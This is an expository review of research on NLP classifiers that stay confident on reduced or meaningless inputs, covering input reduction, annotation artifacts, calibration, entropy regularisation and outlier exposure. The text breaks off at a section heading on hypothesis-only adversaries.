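# Training NLP models not to decide on tiny or meaningless parts of their input: the proposed methods and how well they work

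## How a model can decide on one or two words, and how this is measured

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set. Neural classifiers often score well on test data but return the same label, with about the same confidence, after a researcher deletes all but one or two words, shuffles the words, or removes the passage that should determine the label. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed how much of a text can be deleted without changing the label and proposed a training method to counter this. Other groups have since tried different methods, such as adding unanswerable questions to the training data or giving the model an extra label for nonsense. For each method, it is an open question whether the model learns to use better evidence or only to answer differently when its input looks odd.

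### The tasks, and what a model outputs

Three tasks recur in this work. In natural language inference (NLI), the model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. The best-known dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with about 550,000 pairs. In reading comprehension, the model marks the span of words in a paragraph that answers a question, and researchers mostly use the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Fact verification resembles NLI, but the model checks a claim against a piece of evidence. *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction* (Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2023) uses this task for its experiments. In all three tasks, the input has two parts and the answer should depend on both.

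Inside the network, each of the $K$ labels gets a score, or logit, $z_k$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the model's confidence. (On SQuAD the model picks the first and last word of the span separately, so a prediction carries two confidences.) Entropy measures how spread out the whole set of probabilities is:

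$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

With three labels and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.11. The maximum is about 1.10, reached when each label has a probability of one third.

Nearly all of these models learn by maximum likelihood. Training adjusts the weights to make the right labels of the training examples as probable as possible, by minimising the negative log-likelihood, $-\sum_i \log f(y_i \mid \mathbf{x}_i)$, where $f(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ is the probability the model gives to label $y$ for input $\mathbf{x}$. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a network that gets almost every training example right can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. In one of their image experiments, test error fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which the network was already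 overfitting the likelihood and its probabilities were getting worse.

The loss also has no term for text without a right answer. Every training example has a label, and the loss falls whenever the model gives that label more probability. So training doesn't directly constrain the probabilities the model gives for a one-word question.

### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues' procedure, input reduction, removes the least important word of an input again and again for as long as the prediction stays the same. It needs a definition of importance. Let $y$ be the label the model predicts for the full input $\mathbf{x}$, and let $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ be the input without its $i$-th word, $x_i$. The importance of that word is the probability the prediction loses when the word goes:

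$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid \mathbf{x}) - f(y \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

A large positive value means the model loses confidence without the word, and a negative value means it becomes more confident. The formula cannot detect redundancy, because when two words carry the same information, deleting either one alone changes little and both look unimportant.

Computing $g$ exactly takes one run of the model per word, so Feng and colleagues approximate it. The model represents each word as a vector, its embedding, and the gradient is the slope of the output with respect to that vector. The dot product of the embedding and the gradient estimates, to first order, how much probability the prediction would lose if the embedding were set to zero. One forward and backward pass gives the estimate for every word, and in their experiments it selected the same words for removal as the exact computation.

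The loop then runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the full input and record its prediction.
2. Compute the importance of every remaining word.
3. Delete the least important one and run the model again.
4. If the prediction is unchanged, go back to step 2. If it has changed, restore the word and stop.

The remaining words are the reduced input. On SQuAD, a prediction counts as "unchanged" only if the model picks exactly the same span. The procedure does not use the true answer. Feng and colleagues shorten only the question on SQuAD, not the paragraph, and only the hypothesis on SNLI. Step 2 has to be repeated after each deletion because the ranking changes a lot. In one SQuAD question, deleting a single other word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important.

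Removing the least important word at every step can miss shorter results, so the method adds beam search, which follows several candidate deletions in parallel and keeps the shortest results. The beam width is at most five and narrows as the text shrinks, following $\max(1, \min(5, L-3))$ for a text of $L$ words. With beam search, the average SQuAD question shrank to 2.27 words and the average SNLI hypothesis to 1.50. The models were recurrent networks published in 2017, before large pretrained transformers became common. In one SNLI example, the premise is "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street", which the model labels a contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. When the hypothesis is reduced to "dancing", the model gives the same label with a confidence of 0.706.

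The most instructive example in the paper shows every step of a reduction. The paragraph is about preparations for a Super Bowl, for which the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model answers "Stanford University" at every step.

| Question given to the model | Confidence, start of span | Confidence, end of span | Next word to go |
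|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super ? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super ? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super ? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

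Deleting the first word, "Broncos", makes the question unanswerable, because it could then be about either team and the paragraph gives a different place for each. Yet the gradient ranks "Broncos" as the least important word. The exact formula gives a similar result, with an importance of $0.90 - 0.92 = -0.02$ for the start of the span and $0.89 - 0.88 = 0.01$ for the end. This model ranks spans by the product of their start and end probabilities, which rises from 0.80 for the full question to 0.85 for "Where did practice the Super ?". Feng and colleagues describe the confidence as high throughout. This is true of every line except the last, where deleting "Where" lowers the product to 0.20, though the model still chooses the same span.

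"Where" and "practice" may well have been enough, since the paragraph has "practiced at" directly before "Stanford University". The path alone can't establish this, and researchers later disputed whether the words that survive reduction are the ones a model relies on when it has the full text. The path does show that the team's name made almost no difference to this model's answer.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use a similar procedure to find sufficient input subsets. A sufficient input subset is a smallest set of words that keeps the model's output at or above a chosen threshold $\tau$ when all the others are masked. They mask a word by substituting an average embedding, so the text keeps its length. They mask every word before rebuilding the subset from the last words masked. The output can fall below the threshold and later recover, so a loop that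 stopped at the first failure would miss any smaller subset that appears after the recovery. After finding one subset, they mask it and search for another until the remaining words no longer support the decision, so a single prediction may have several separate sufficient subsets.

### Annotation artifacts

Such behaviour comes partly from the data. For SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. People who write many of these fall into habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that entailed hypotheses often use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", neutral ones often add a purpose or a modifier ("tall", "sad"), and contradictions often use "nobody", "no" and "sleeping", which contradicts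 nearly any activity. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their sample entailment for "Two dogs are running through a field" was "There are animals outdoors".

An annotation artifact is a pattern of this sort, left by the way people wrote the dataset, that predicts the label without anyone doing the task. To measure how well artifacts predict labels, Gururangan and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right, while always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%. On the two test sets of the more varied MultiNLI dataset, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for guessing. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test at around the same time with a neural sentence encoder and reached 69.00% on SNLI. Their hypothesis-only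 model beat the majority guess on six of the ten datasets they tried and did no better than it on the other four.

Reading comprehension has similar gaps. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) describes a question-only model that scored 91% on one synthetic task, where the best standard model scored 93%. It also describes datasets in which the first few words are enough to answer many questions. Models that receive only part of the input are called partial-input models.

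A partial-input model's success proves that the data allow the shortcut, but a model with the full input may not take it. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into the examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("Easy") and those it got wrong ("Hard"), then ran three of the strongest NLI models of the time on both. The models scored between 92.4% and 93.4% on Easy and between 69.4% and 72.7% on Hard. The large drop suggests that they relied heavily on artifacts, although Hard examples may be harder for other reasons too. The Hard scores are still well above what ignoring the premise would give, so the models made some use of the premise.

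Feng and colleagues took fifty reduced hypotheses from each class, all made with one model, and fed them to a second model with a different architecture. The second model made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Patterns learned from shared training data would produce that kind of transfer, but a quirk of one network's weights probably wouldn't.

Artifacts are hard to remove. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the individual examples are not wrong. A dog is an animal, for instance, and a model should know that. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word only in the other two classes, where it would become a new artifact. Hypothesis length is also a cue in SNLI, where about half of the hypotheses of five words or fewer are entailments and about half of those with twelve or more are neutral. Input reduction shortens the hypothesis, so it changes this cue while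 removing others.

### Calibration

Where an input has a right answer, there is a clear standard for how confident a model should be. A model is calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8, 80% are correct, and likewise at every other level. In practice researchers estimate the departure from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions:

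$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose an NLI model makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a confidence of 0.95, and 51 of those are right, so their accuracy is 0.85 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.65, and 24 of those are right, so their accuracy is 0.60 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the predictions: $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$, or 8%.

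A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model is useful, or that its confidence is reasonable on meaningless input. A model that gives every label a probability of one third on a balanced three-label test has an ECE of zero but does no better than guessing. Computing ECE also requires right answers, and "did practice Super ?" has none that a reader could work out from the question. A model could be perfectly calibrated on the SQuAD test set and still give 0.9 confidence to its answers to questions like that one, because the test set contains no such questions. Even where right answers exist, good calibration on one dataset doesn't reliably carry over to another. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison of methods in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated as the test data moved away from the training data.

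Temperature scaling, one of two standard corrections for overconfidence often used as baselines, divides all logits by a single number $T$, chosen on held-out data after training. A $T$ above 1 spreads the probabilities out. In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a sentiment classifier from 6.63% to 1.84%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising a classifier's temperature always raises its entropy, and that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted label. Inputs shortened by input reduction therefore keep their labels after scaling. If "dancing" gets the label "contradiction" before scaling, it still does afterwards, with lower confidence.

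Label smoothing replaces each training target $y_k$, which is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others, with $y_k(1-\alpha) + \alpha/K$, where $K$ is the number of labels. With three labels and $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets are about 0.933 for the right label and 0.033 for each of the others. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that it lowered the ECE of an image classifier from 0.071 to 0.035, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.022. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) studies the method in language models, whose calibration can suffer under standard fine-tuning. Like temperature scaling, label smoothing treats all inputs alike, so it does not specifically target text whose evidence has been removed.

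### Judging a remedy

Feng and colleagues judged their remedy mainly by how long the reduced inputs became and how well people could answer from them. Before any remedy, crowd workers' score on SQuAD dropped from 80.58 to 31.72 when they saw only the reduced question. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) uses two more measures, both on invalid inputs, which are texts altered until no label of the task applies, for instance by sorting the words alphabetically. Agreement is the percentage of examples whose predicted label stays the same after the alteration. Confidence is the average probability of the predicted label on the altered text. It should be near $1/N$ for a task with $N$ labels. RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, kept its label for 79.1% of MultiNLI examples when the hypotheses were sorted alphabetically, where chance is 33.3%.

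Calibration and accuracy on ordinary inputs bring the total to six measures. Each can improve for a reason that has little to do with the model making better use of its input.

| Measure | What a remedy should do to it | What else can produce the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of reduced inputs | Raise it | The model switches label as soon as text looks odd, so reduction stops early |
| Human accuracy on reduced inputs | Raise it | Longer remnants give people more to go on, whichever words they contain |
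| Agreement on invalid inputs | Bring it down to chance | The model gives one default label to all odd text |
| Confidence on invalid inputs | Bring it down to $1/N$ | The model is less confident about everything |
| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Keep it or raise it | The test set has the same artifacts as the training set |
| ECE on ordinary inputs | Keep it or lower it | Someone tuned a single temperature |

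An example can also count as agreement when the model has little confidence in its answer. If a model gives the labels probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 for a scrambled hypothesis, it is about as uncertain as it can be, but the example still counts as agreement if the 0.34 falls on the original label.

The table reflects two different aims, lower confidence on stripped inputs and better use of the evidence in full inputs. A method can achieve the first without the second. Suppose a filter is added to an SNLI model so that any hypothesis with fewer than four words gets a random label with a confidence of one third. Reduced hypotheses get longer, confidence on one-word hypotheses drops to chance, and test accuracy hardly changes, since few real hypotheses are that short. But the underlying model is unchanged and still relies on the same artifacts. Conversely, a model might weigh premise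 and hypothesis properly on every real pair and still give a confidence of 0.9 on the one-word hypothesis "dancing", because no training example covered such a case.

The first aim is worth having on its own where people submit fragments or garbled text. Testing the second requires complete, well-formed inputs whose right answer depends on the part the model might be skipping. Such inputs can come from the Hard subset of SNLI or from small edits to existing inputs. In the Super Bowl question, replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" changes the right answer to the San Jose State practice facility. A model that still answers "Stanford University" shows undersensitivity, meaning that it keeps its prediction when the input changes in a way that should change it. The new question is as long and as grammatical as the old one, so a model that has only learned to be less confident on odd text should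 not be less confident here.

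## Training for uncertainty on reduced inputs, 2018

Feng and colleagues wanted a model to become unsure when the words needed to decide are missing, so they fine-tuned existing models with an extra term in the training objective that rewards uncertainty on reduced inputs. They tried this on SQuAD, SNLI and visual question answering (VQA), where the model answers a question about a photograph. For VQA, they shortened the question and left the image unchanged.

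### Rubbish examples

Training for uncertainty on reduced inputs addresses a problem diagnosed in work on images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) discuss "rubbish class" examples, degenerate inputs that a person would not put in any of the categories. They generated 10,000 images of random noise, gave them to a network trained on handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever some digit got a probability above 0.5. The network erred on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. They would prefer a classifier to spread its probability almost evenly over the labels on such inputs. They attribute the errors to neural networks behaving much like linear functions, whose outputs become more extreme the further an input lies from the training data.

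Feng and colleagues applied the idea to text. They consider reduced inputs rubbish examples because people can make little sense of them, yet the model stays confident. Reduced inputs are also a harder case than noise, since they can be very close to valid inputs. Deleting "Broncos" was enough to make the Super Bowl question invalid. The researchers argue that the model doesn't lower its confidence on such inputs because it was never trained to.

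This description suits some reduced inputs better than others. Crowd workers' accuracy on SNLI entailments fell from 76.40% with the full hypothesis to 27.66% with the reduced one. On contradictions it fell only from 76.20% to 60.60%, and on neutral pairs it changed little (55.40% to 52.66%). In one example, the premise describes a man who has his mouth open and is adjusting dials. The hypothesis "a man is sleeping" is reduced to "sleeping", which a person could also reasonably call a contradiction.

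"Sleeping" is also one of SNLI's annotation artifacts, associated with the contradiction label. Feng and colleagues knew about such artifacts but attributed the behaviour mainly to poor uncertainty estimates. The right remedy depends on the cause. If a word is associated with one label in the training data, some confidence in that label is justified. Training the model to be unsure when it sees the word alone suppresses that confidence, but the model may still rely on the word in full sentences. Other researchers tested the overconfidence explanation directly only between 2021 and 2023.

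One of two simpler fixes that Feng and colleagues considered was to stop training sooner, since Guo and colleagues had linked overconfidence to overfitting of the likelihood. They tested this by running input reduction on the SQuAD model after each pass through the training data, and it shortened questions in much the same way on the earlier versions. They concluded that the problem needed a new training objective. The result also weakens overfitting as an explanation, because a model that had not yet overfitted should have done better.

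They rejected temperature scaling, the other proposed fix, without testing it. They argued that it treats all inputs alike, so it cannot single out reduced ones. A temperature high enough to make the model unsure about one-word questions would also make it unsure about full questions. Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out data come from the same distribution as the test data, but a held-out set of ordinary questions contains nothing like a one-word question.

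### The objective

The method is a form of entropy regularisation. Take $N$ ordinary training examples and $M$ reduced inputs, and let $H_j$ be the entropy of the model's output on the $j$-th reduced input. Fine-tuning maximises

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log f(y_i \mid \mathbf{x}_i) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{M} H_j$$

The left-hand sum is the usual log-likelihood. The right-hand sum rewards uncertainty on the reduced inputs, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The reduced inputs need no labels, because the target for all of them is equal probabilities.

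Suppose an SNLI model gives a one-word hypothesis probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The entropy is

$$-(0.97 \log 0.97 + 0.02 \log 0.02 + 0.01 \log 0.01) \approx 0.030 + 0.078 + 0.046 \approx 0.15$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With the new term, the model gains by moving from 0.15 towards the three-label maximum of 1.10.

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues had already used the entropy term in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017), as a "confidence penalty" on ordinary training examples to improve accuracy on unseen data. It lowered a digit classifier's test error from 1.28% to 1.17% and a language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, from 78.4 to 74.7. On an ordinary example, the penalty conflicts with the likelihood term, which improves as the model puts more probability on the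 right label. Feng and colleagues applied the penalty to inputs they treated as having no right label, so the two terms conflict only because they act on the same weights.

Pereyra and colleagues also give the gradient of the entropy with respect to each logit:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(-\log p_i - H)$$

For the probabilities above, the gradient is about −0.120 for the top label and +0.075 and +0.045 for the others, so a training step lowers the top score and raises the other two. But at probabilities of 0.9998, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the gradient for the top label is only about −0.002, so the push towards uncertainty is weakest on the inputs where the model is most overconfident.

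### The training procedure

Starting from a model that had already learned its task, Feng and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. Run input reduction with beam search on every training example. Beam search often finds several shortest versions of the same input, and all of them go into the collection.
2. Update the model on two batches of ordinary examples to raise the log-likelihood.
3. Update it on two batches drawn at random from the reduced inputs to raise the entropy, then return to step 2.

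For SQuAD and SNLI, the learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda$ was $10^{-3}$. For VQA, both were $10^{-4}$. These small values of $\lambda$ are a poor guide to how strongly the entropy term acted, because each term had its own Adam optimiser. Adam, a standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight updates, divides every update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor in front of a loss that has its own optimiser largely cancels out.

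To evaluate the fine-tuned model, they reran input reduction on validation examples using that model. This is a fairer test than rechecking the old reduced inputs, because the search can find new short inputs on which the fine-tuned model keeps its answer.

### Results

The models did about as well on ordinary inputs as before, and their reduced inputs became longer.

| | Reduced length before (words) | Reduced length after (words) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
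|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

According to one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 in a new lighting system, and Tesla used the money for his Colorado Springs experiments. The original model answers the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on ?" with "Colorado Springs experiments" at a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cuts the question to "did", the model's confidence rises to 0.91. For the fine-tuned model, reduction stops at "spend Astor money on ?", where the confidence is 0.52. A reader could still answer this shorter question.

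Another paragraph mentions two teams that the Broncos beat, the Steelers in the divisional round and the Patriots in the AFC Championship Game. Before fine-tuning, the question "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" shrank to "Who the defeat the", which could refer to either team. After fine-tuning, it shrinks to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game", which keeps the words needed to identify the right one.

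The SNLI examples are more mixed. "Two man is dancing on the street", paired with a premise about a man and a woman, shrank to "dancing" before the training and shrinks to "two man dancing" after it, which contains the contradiction. The confidence hardly changes, though (0.706 before, 0.717 after). The reduced version of "a man is sleeping" goes from "sleeping" to "man sleeping", which still contains the artifact. In a third pair, the premise describes a tan dog jumping over a toy and the hypothesis is "a dog playing". The reduced hypothesis changes from "dog", which the premise plainly entails, to "playing", for which entailment is less clear.

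Feng and colleagues also repeated two human tests they had run on the original models. For each task, they took 200 examples that the model had classified correctly. In the accuracy test, one group of crowd workers answered from the full inputs and another from the reduced ones. For the preference test, they made a second short version of each example by deleting random words until it was as short as the reduced input. Workers saw the original and chose between the two short versions, so 50% means no preference. SQuAD accuracy is an F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

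| | Accuracy, full input | Accuracy, reduced, before | Accuracy, reduced, after | Preferred to random, before | Preferred to random, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 | 53.70 | 62.75 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 32.37 | 42.31 | 50.62 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.50 | 50.64 | 58.94 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 63.90 | 49.87 | 56.92 |
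| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 51.85 | 61.60 | 61.88 |

### How much the remedy mitigated

Feng and colleagues conclude from these figures that the pathologies "have been mitigated". That is a fair description of the partial improvement on SQuAD, where reduction had lowered human accuracy by 48.86 points and the remedy recovered 19.89 of them, about 41%. It recovered about 32% of the loss on VQA and less than 10% on SNLI entailments. People still score only 32.37% on the reduced SNLI entailments, compared with 76.40% when they see the full hypothesis and about 33% for random guessing among the three labels.

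Human accuracy on SNLI's neutral class fell by about two points, although the hypotheses had become longer on average. Feng and colleagues write that human accuracy increased on all three tasks, which leaves out this drop. The drop may well be noise, because with 200 examples, one standard error on a percentage near 50 is about 3.5 points, and it is larger for a single SNLI class if the 200 examples cover all three classes. The SNLI accuracy changes are all too small to be strong evidence in either direction, but the SQuAD and VQA gains are large enough.

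The extra length of the new reduced inputs affects the preference test less than the accuracy test, because workers compare two short versions of the same length. Preference for the reduced inputs rose by seven to nine points on SQuAD and on each SNLI class, which suggests that the remaining words made more sense as well as being more numerous. The evidence is still modest, because preference did not change on VQA and only reached 50.62% on SNLI entailment, where workers went from disliking the reduced hypotheses to having no preference. Some of the increase could also come from length, since workers have almost nothing to choose between when each version has only one word left.

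Feng and colleagues don't report the model's average entropy on reduced inputs after fine-tuning, although this is what the new term trains. They report its confidence on these inputs for individual examples, but not as an average. The length of the reduced inputs is an indirect measure of uncertainty, because input reduction depends only on whether the prediction changes, and a model that is almost perfectly unsure can keep its label or lose it because of a tiny difference.

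This may partly explain why SQuAD questions lengthened much more than SNLI hypotheses. A nearly uniform output over three labels will often keep the old label by chance, while a nearly uniform output over all positions in a paragraph will rarely pick the same span. VQA doesn't fit this explanation very well, since it also has many possible answers but its questions lengthened by only 0.57 words. However, its fine-tuning used a lower learning rate and a smaller $\lambda$.

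Feng and colleagues also did not test the fine-tuned models on complete inputs whose answer depends on a neglected word, such as the Super Bowl question with the other team's name or the Hard subset of SNLI. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change, which shows that fine-tuning did no harm. But this is weak evidence about which words the models use on full text, because the validation examples contain the same artifacts as the training examples.

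### The random-reduction control

To test whether some of the effect came from showing the model short inputs, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models on inputs shortened at random to the same lengths as the reduced ones. These models didn't become more accurate on ordinary inputs, and their reduced inputs didn't get longer. So the gains depended on which words the training fragments contained.

A likely reason is that input reduction selects fragments that don't change the model's answer. After random deletion, the model will often have already changed its answer or lost confidence, so the entropy term has less to correct. Goodfellow and colleagues found something similar with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Training on these examples made their network more resistant, but networks trained on random pixel noise of the same size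 still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial images, depending on the type of noise. The researchers describe adversarial training as a way of searching noisy inputs for hard cases.

The control does not show that the model trained on random fragments remained overconfident. Feng and colleagues judged that model by the length of its reduced inputs, and it could have become less confident on short text without changing the labels it predicted. The control also does not rule out a narrower shortcut. Input reduction produces fragments with a distinctive style, such as "is the risk the" or "the based", and a model could learn to be less confident on text in that style without relying more on the words that matter in a complete question.

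### Fooling images

An earlier experiment on images shows how such a shortcut can arise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images by repeatedly mutating them and keeping those that a classifier labelled most confidently. Some of the results were abstract patterns that no person would recognise, yet the classifier labelled them with more than 99% confidence. The researchers then retrained the classifier with these fooling images as an extra class, and evolved new images against the retrained network.

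Retraining did not help a handwritten-digit classifier. After Nguyen and colleagues had retrained it for 15 rounds, the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, one round of retraining cut the median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%.

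To see what the ImageNet classifier had learned, Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred on a website using the same kind of image generator. It put 45 of them in the fooling class. The classifier had learned features of the generator's style and did not need to learn whether a picture showed a recognisable object. This explains why new fooling images from that generator were harder to evolve.

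Feng and colleagues ran only one round on text. They generated reduced inputs with the original model, fine-tuned it on them and reduced inputs again to measure the result, but did not train on the new remnants. The second reduction still found new remnants, shortening the average SNLI hypothesis to 2.20 words. Further rounds might have made the remnants longer, or might have had the same result as with the digit classifier.

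### Outlier exposure

A few months later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed a close relative of the method. They fine-tuned classifiers to give nearly equal probabilities on a large set of real data from elsewhere, with the aim of detecting out-of-distribution inputs. To the usual loss they added $\lambda$ times the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the model's output on an outlier $\mathbf{x}'$:

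$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log f(k \mid \mathbf{x}')$$

Minimising this has the same ideal result as maximising entropy, a uniform output, but it gives a much larger gradient when the model is confident. The gradient with respect to each logit is $p_i - 1/K$. For the output of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, this is 0.64 for the top label, and it does not shrink as the model approaches certainty. The entropy term's gradient for the same label is only 0.12 in size.

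For text, Hendrycks and colleagues trained small recurrent classifiers of newsgroup posts, questions and film reviews. They used Wikipedia sentences as outliers in training and tested on outliers from other sources. They set $\lambda = 1$, chosen so that accuracy on the original task barely fell. They then set a confidence threshold that caught 90% of the outliers and counted the share of ordinary texts it wrongly flagged. The training reduced this share from 74.9% to 27.3% for film reviews, from 42.4% to 4.9% for newsgroup posts, and from 43.5% to 0.8% for questions. They also tried giving the classifier an extra class for rejected inputs, but this worked less well than training for uniform outputs.

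Their experiments on the choice of outliers are relevant to reduced inputs. When they made outliers by adding noise to training images, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before. In the text experiments, they had to preprocess the Wikipedia sentences to resemble the task's own data, because otherwise the network could distinguish the outliers by easy cues. Training an image classifier on outliers from 30 classes instead of ten raised a summary score for detection from 78.5% to 85.1%, and further classes added little. A set of reduced inputs comes from a single kind of corruption, much like the noisy images. Feng and colleagues tested their models on reduced inputs only, so their results don't show how the models would respond to shuffled words or an irrelevant sentence.

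Outlier exposure generalizes further than that, but a deliberate search can still find inputs that make the classifier overconfident. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) tested a classifier trained with outlier exposure on ten classes of objects and animals. Its confidence was low, as intended, on an image of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of those classes. They then searched for the barely noticeable change to the image that would raise its confidence most, and the classifier became overconfident again.

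*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) compares how well classifiers detect outliers before and after an attacker alters them. The detection score is the chance that an ordinary image gets higher confidence than an outlier, so random guessing scores 50%. A classifier trained with outlier exposure scored 96.1% on unaltered outliers and 7.6% under attack. A method built to give guarantees scored 96.0% on unaltered outliers and 44.1% under attack.

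Bitterwolf and colleagues describe an earlier defence that searches for the worst alteration of each outlier during training and lowers the model's confidence there. The equivalent for text would be to rerun input reduction on the current model throughout fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues computed their reduced inputs only once, before fine-tuning, so the model may have kept training against weaknesses it no longer had. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that even the repeated search gives no guarantee, and they replaced it with a mathematical upper bound on the confidence anywhere near an outlier. For the chimpanzee, that bound was 22.7% for any class, compared with 10% for complete uncertainty.

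A more basic objection applies to any method that uses a uniform output to signal that something is wrong with the input, because the same output can mean that the right label is unclear. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the task at all, and counts outlier exposure among the interventions that do not resolve the confusion. In NLI, careful readers may split between "neutral" and "entailment" on a complete pair, and a good model should be unsure about it. Entropy regularisation trains the model to be unsure about a hypothesis reduced to "dancing" too. Someone who sees only the probabilities can't tell whether to get a second opinion on the pair or ask for the rest of the sentence.

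## Training against predictors that see only part of the input, 2019 to 2022

Entropy regularisation targets misplaced confidence. From 2019, several groups attributed the problem to the training data instead. A classifier that never reads the premise gets about two thirds of SNLI's labels right, so a model trained to maximise likelihood on SNLI benefits from learning the same shortcut. Most of the new methods leave the training examples unchanged and reduce how much the model benefits from the shortcut.

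### What the data reward

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, state this view most precisely. They split an input $x$ into two components. One, $g(x)$, is the meaning of the two sentences, and its relation to the label stays the same everywhere. The other, $b(x)$, consists of features such as the word "not", which happen to predict the label in one dataset. If the two are independent given the label, then

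$$p(x, y) = p(g(x) \mid y)\; p(y \mid b(x))\; p(b(x))$$

The middle factor changes between training and use. In the training data, "not" is associated with contradiction because of crowd workers' writing habits. People who later use the system write "not" for other reasons, so a model that relies on the word may decide that "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love cats". He and colleagues place the bias in the relation between features and labels, not in the features themselves. Deleting "not" from the data would not solve this, because a model needs the word to understand the sentence.

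*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy dataset to show that a model can fit its training data without learning the task. Every premise and hypothesis is the letter a or b, and the premise entails the hypothesis only if the letters match. In the training set, every entailed hypothesis also has a c added to the end. A standard model fitted this training set perfectly by relying on the c, but it scored 50% on test pairs without the c, no better than guessing.

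### An adversary that reads only the hypothesis

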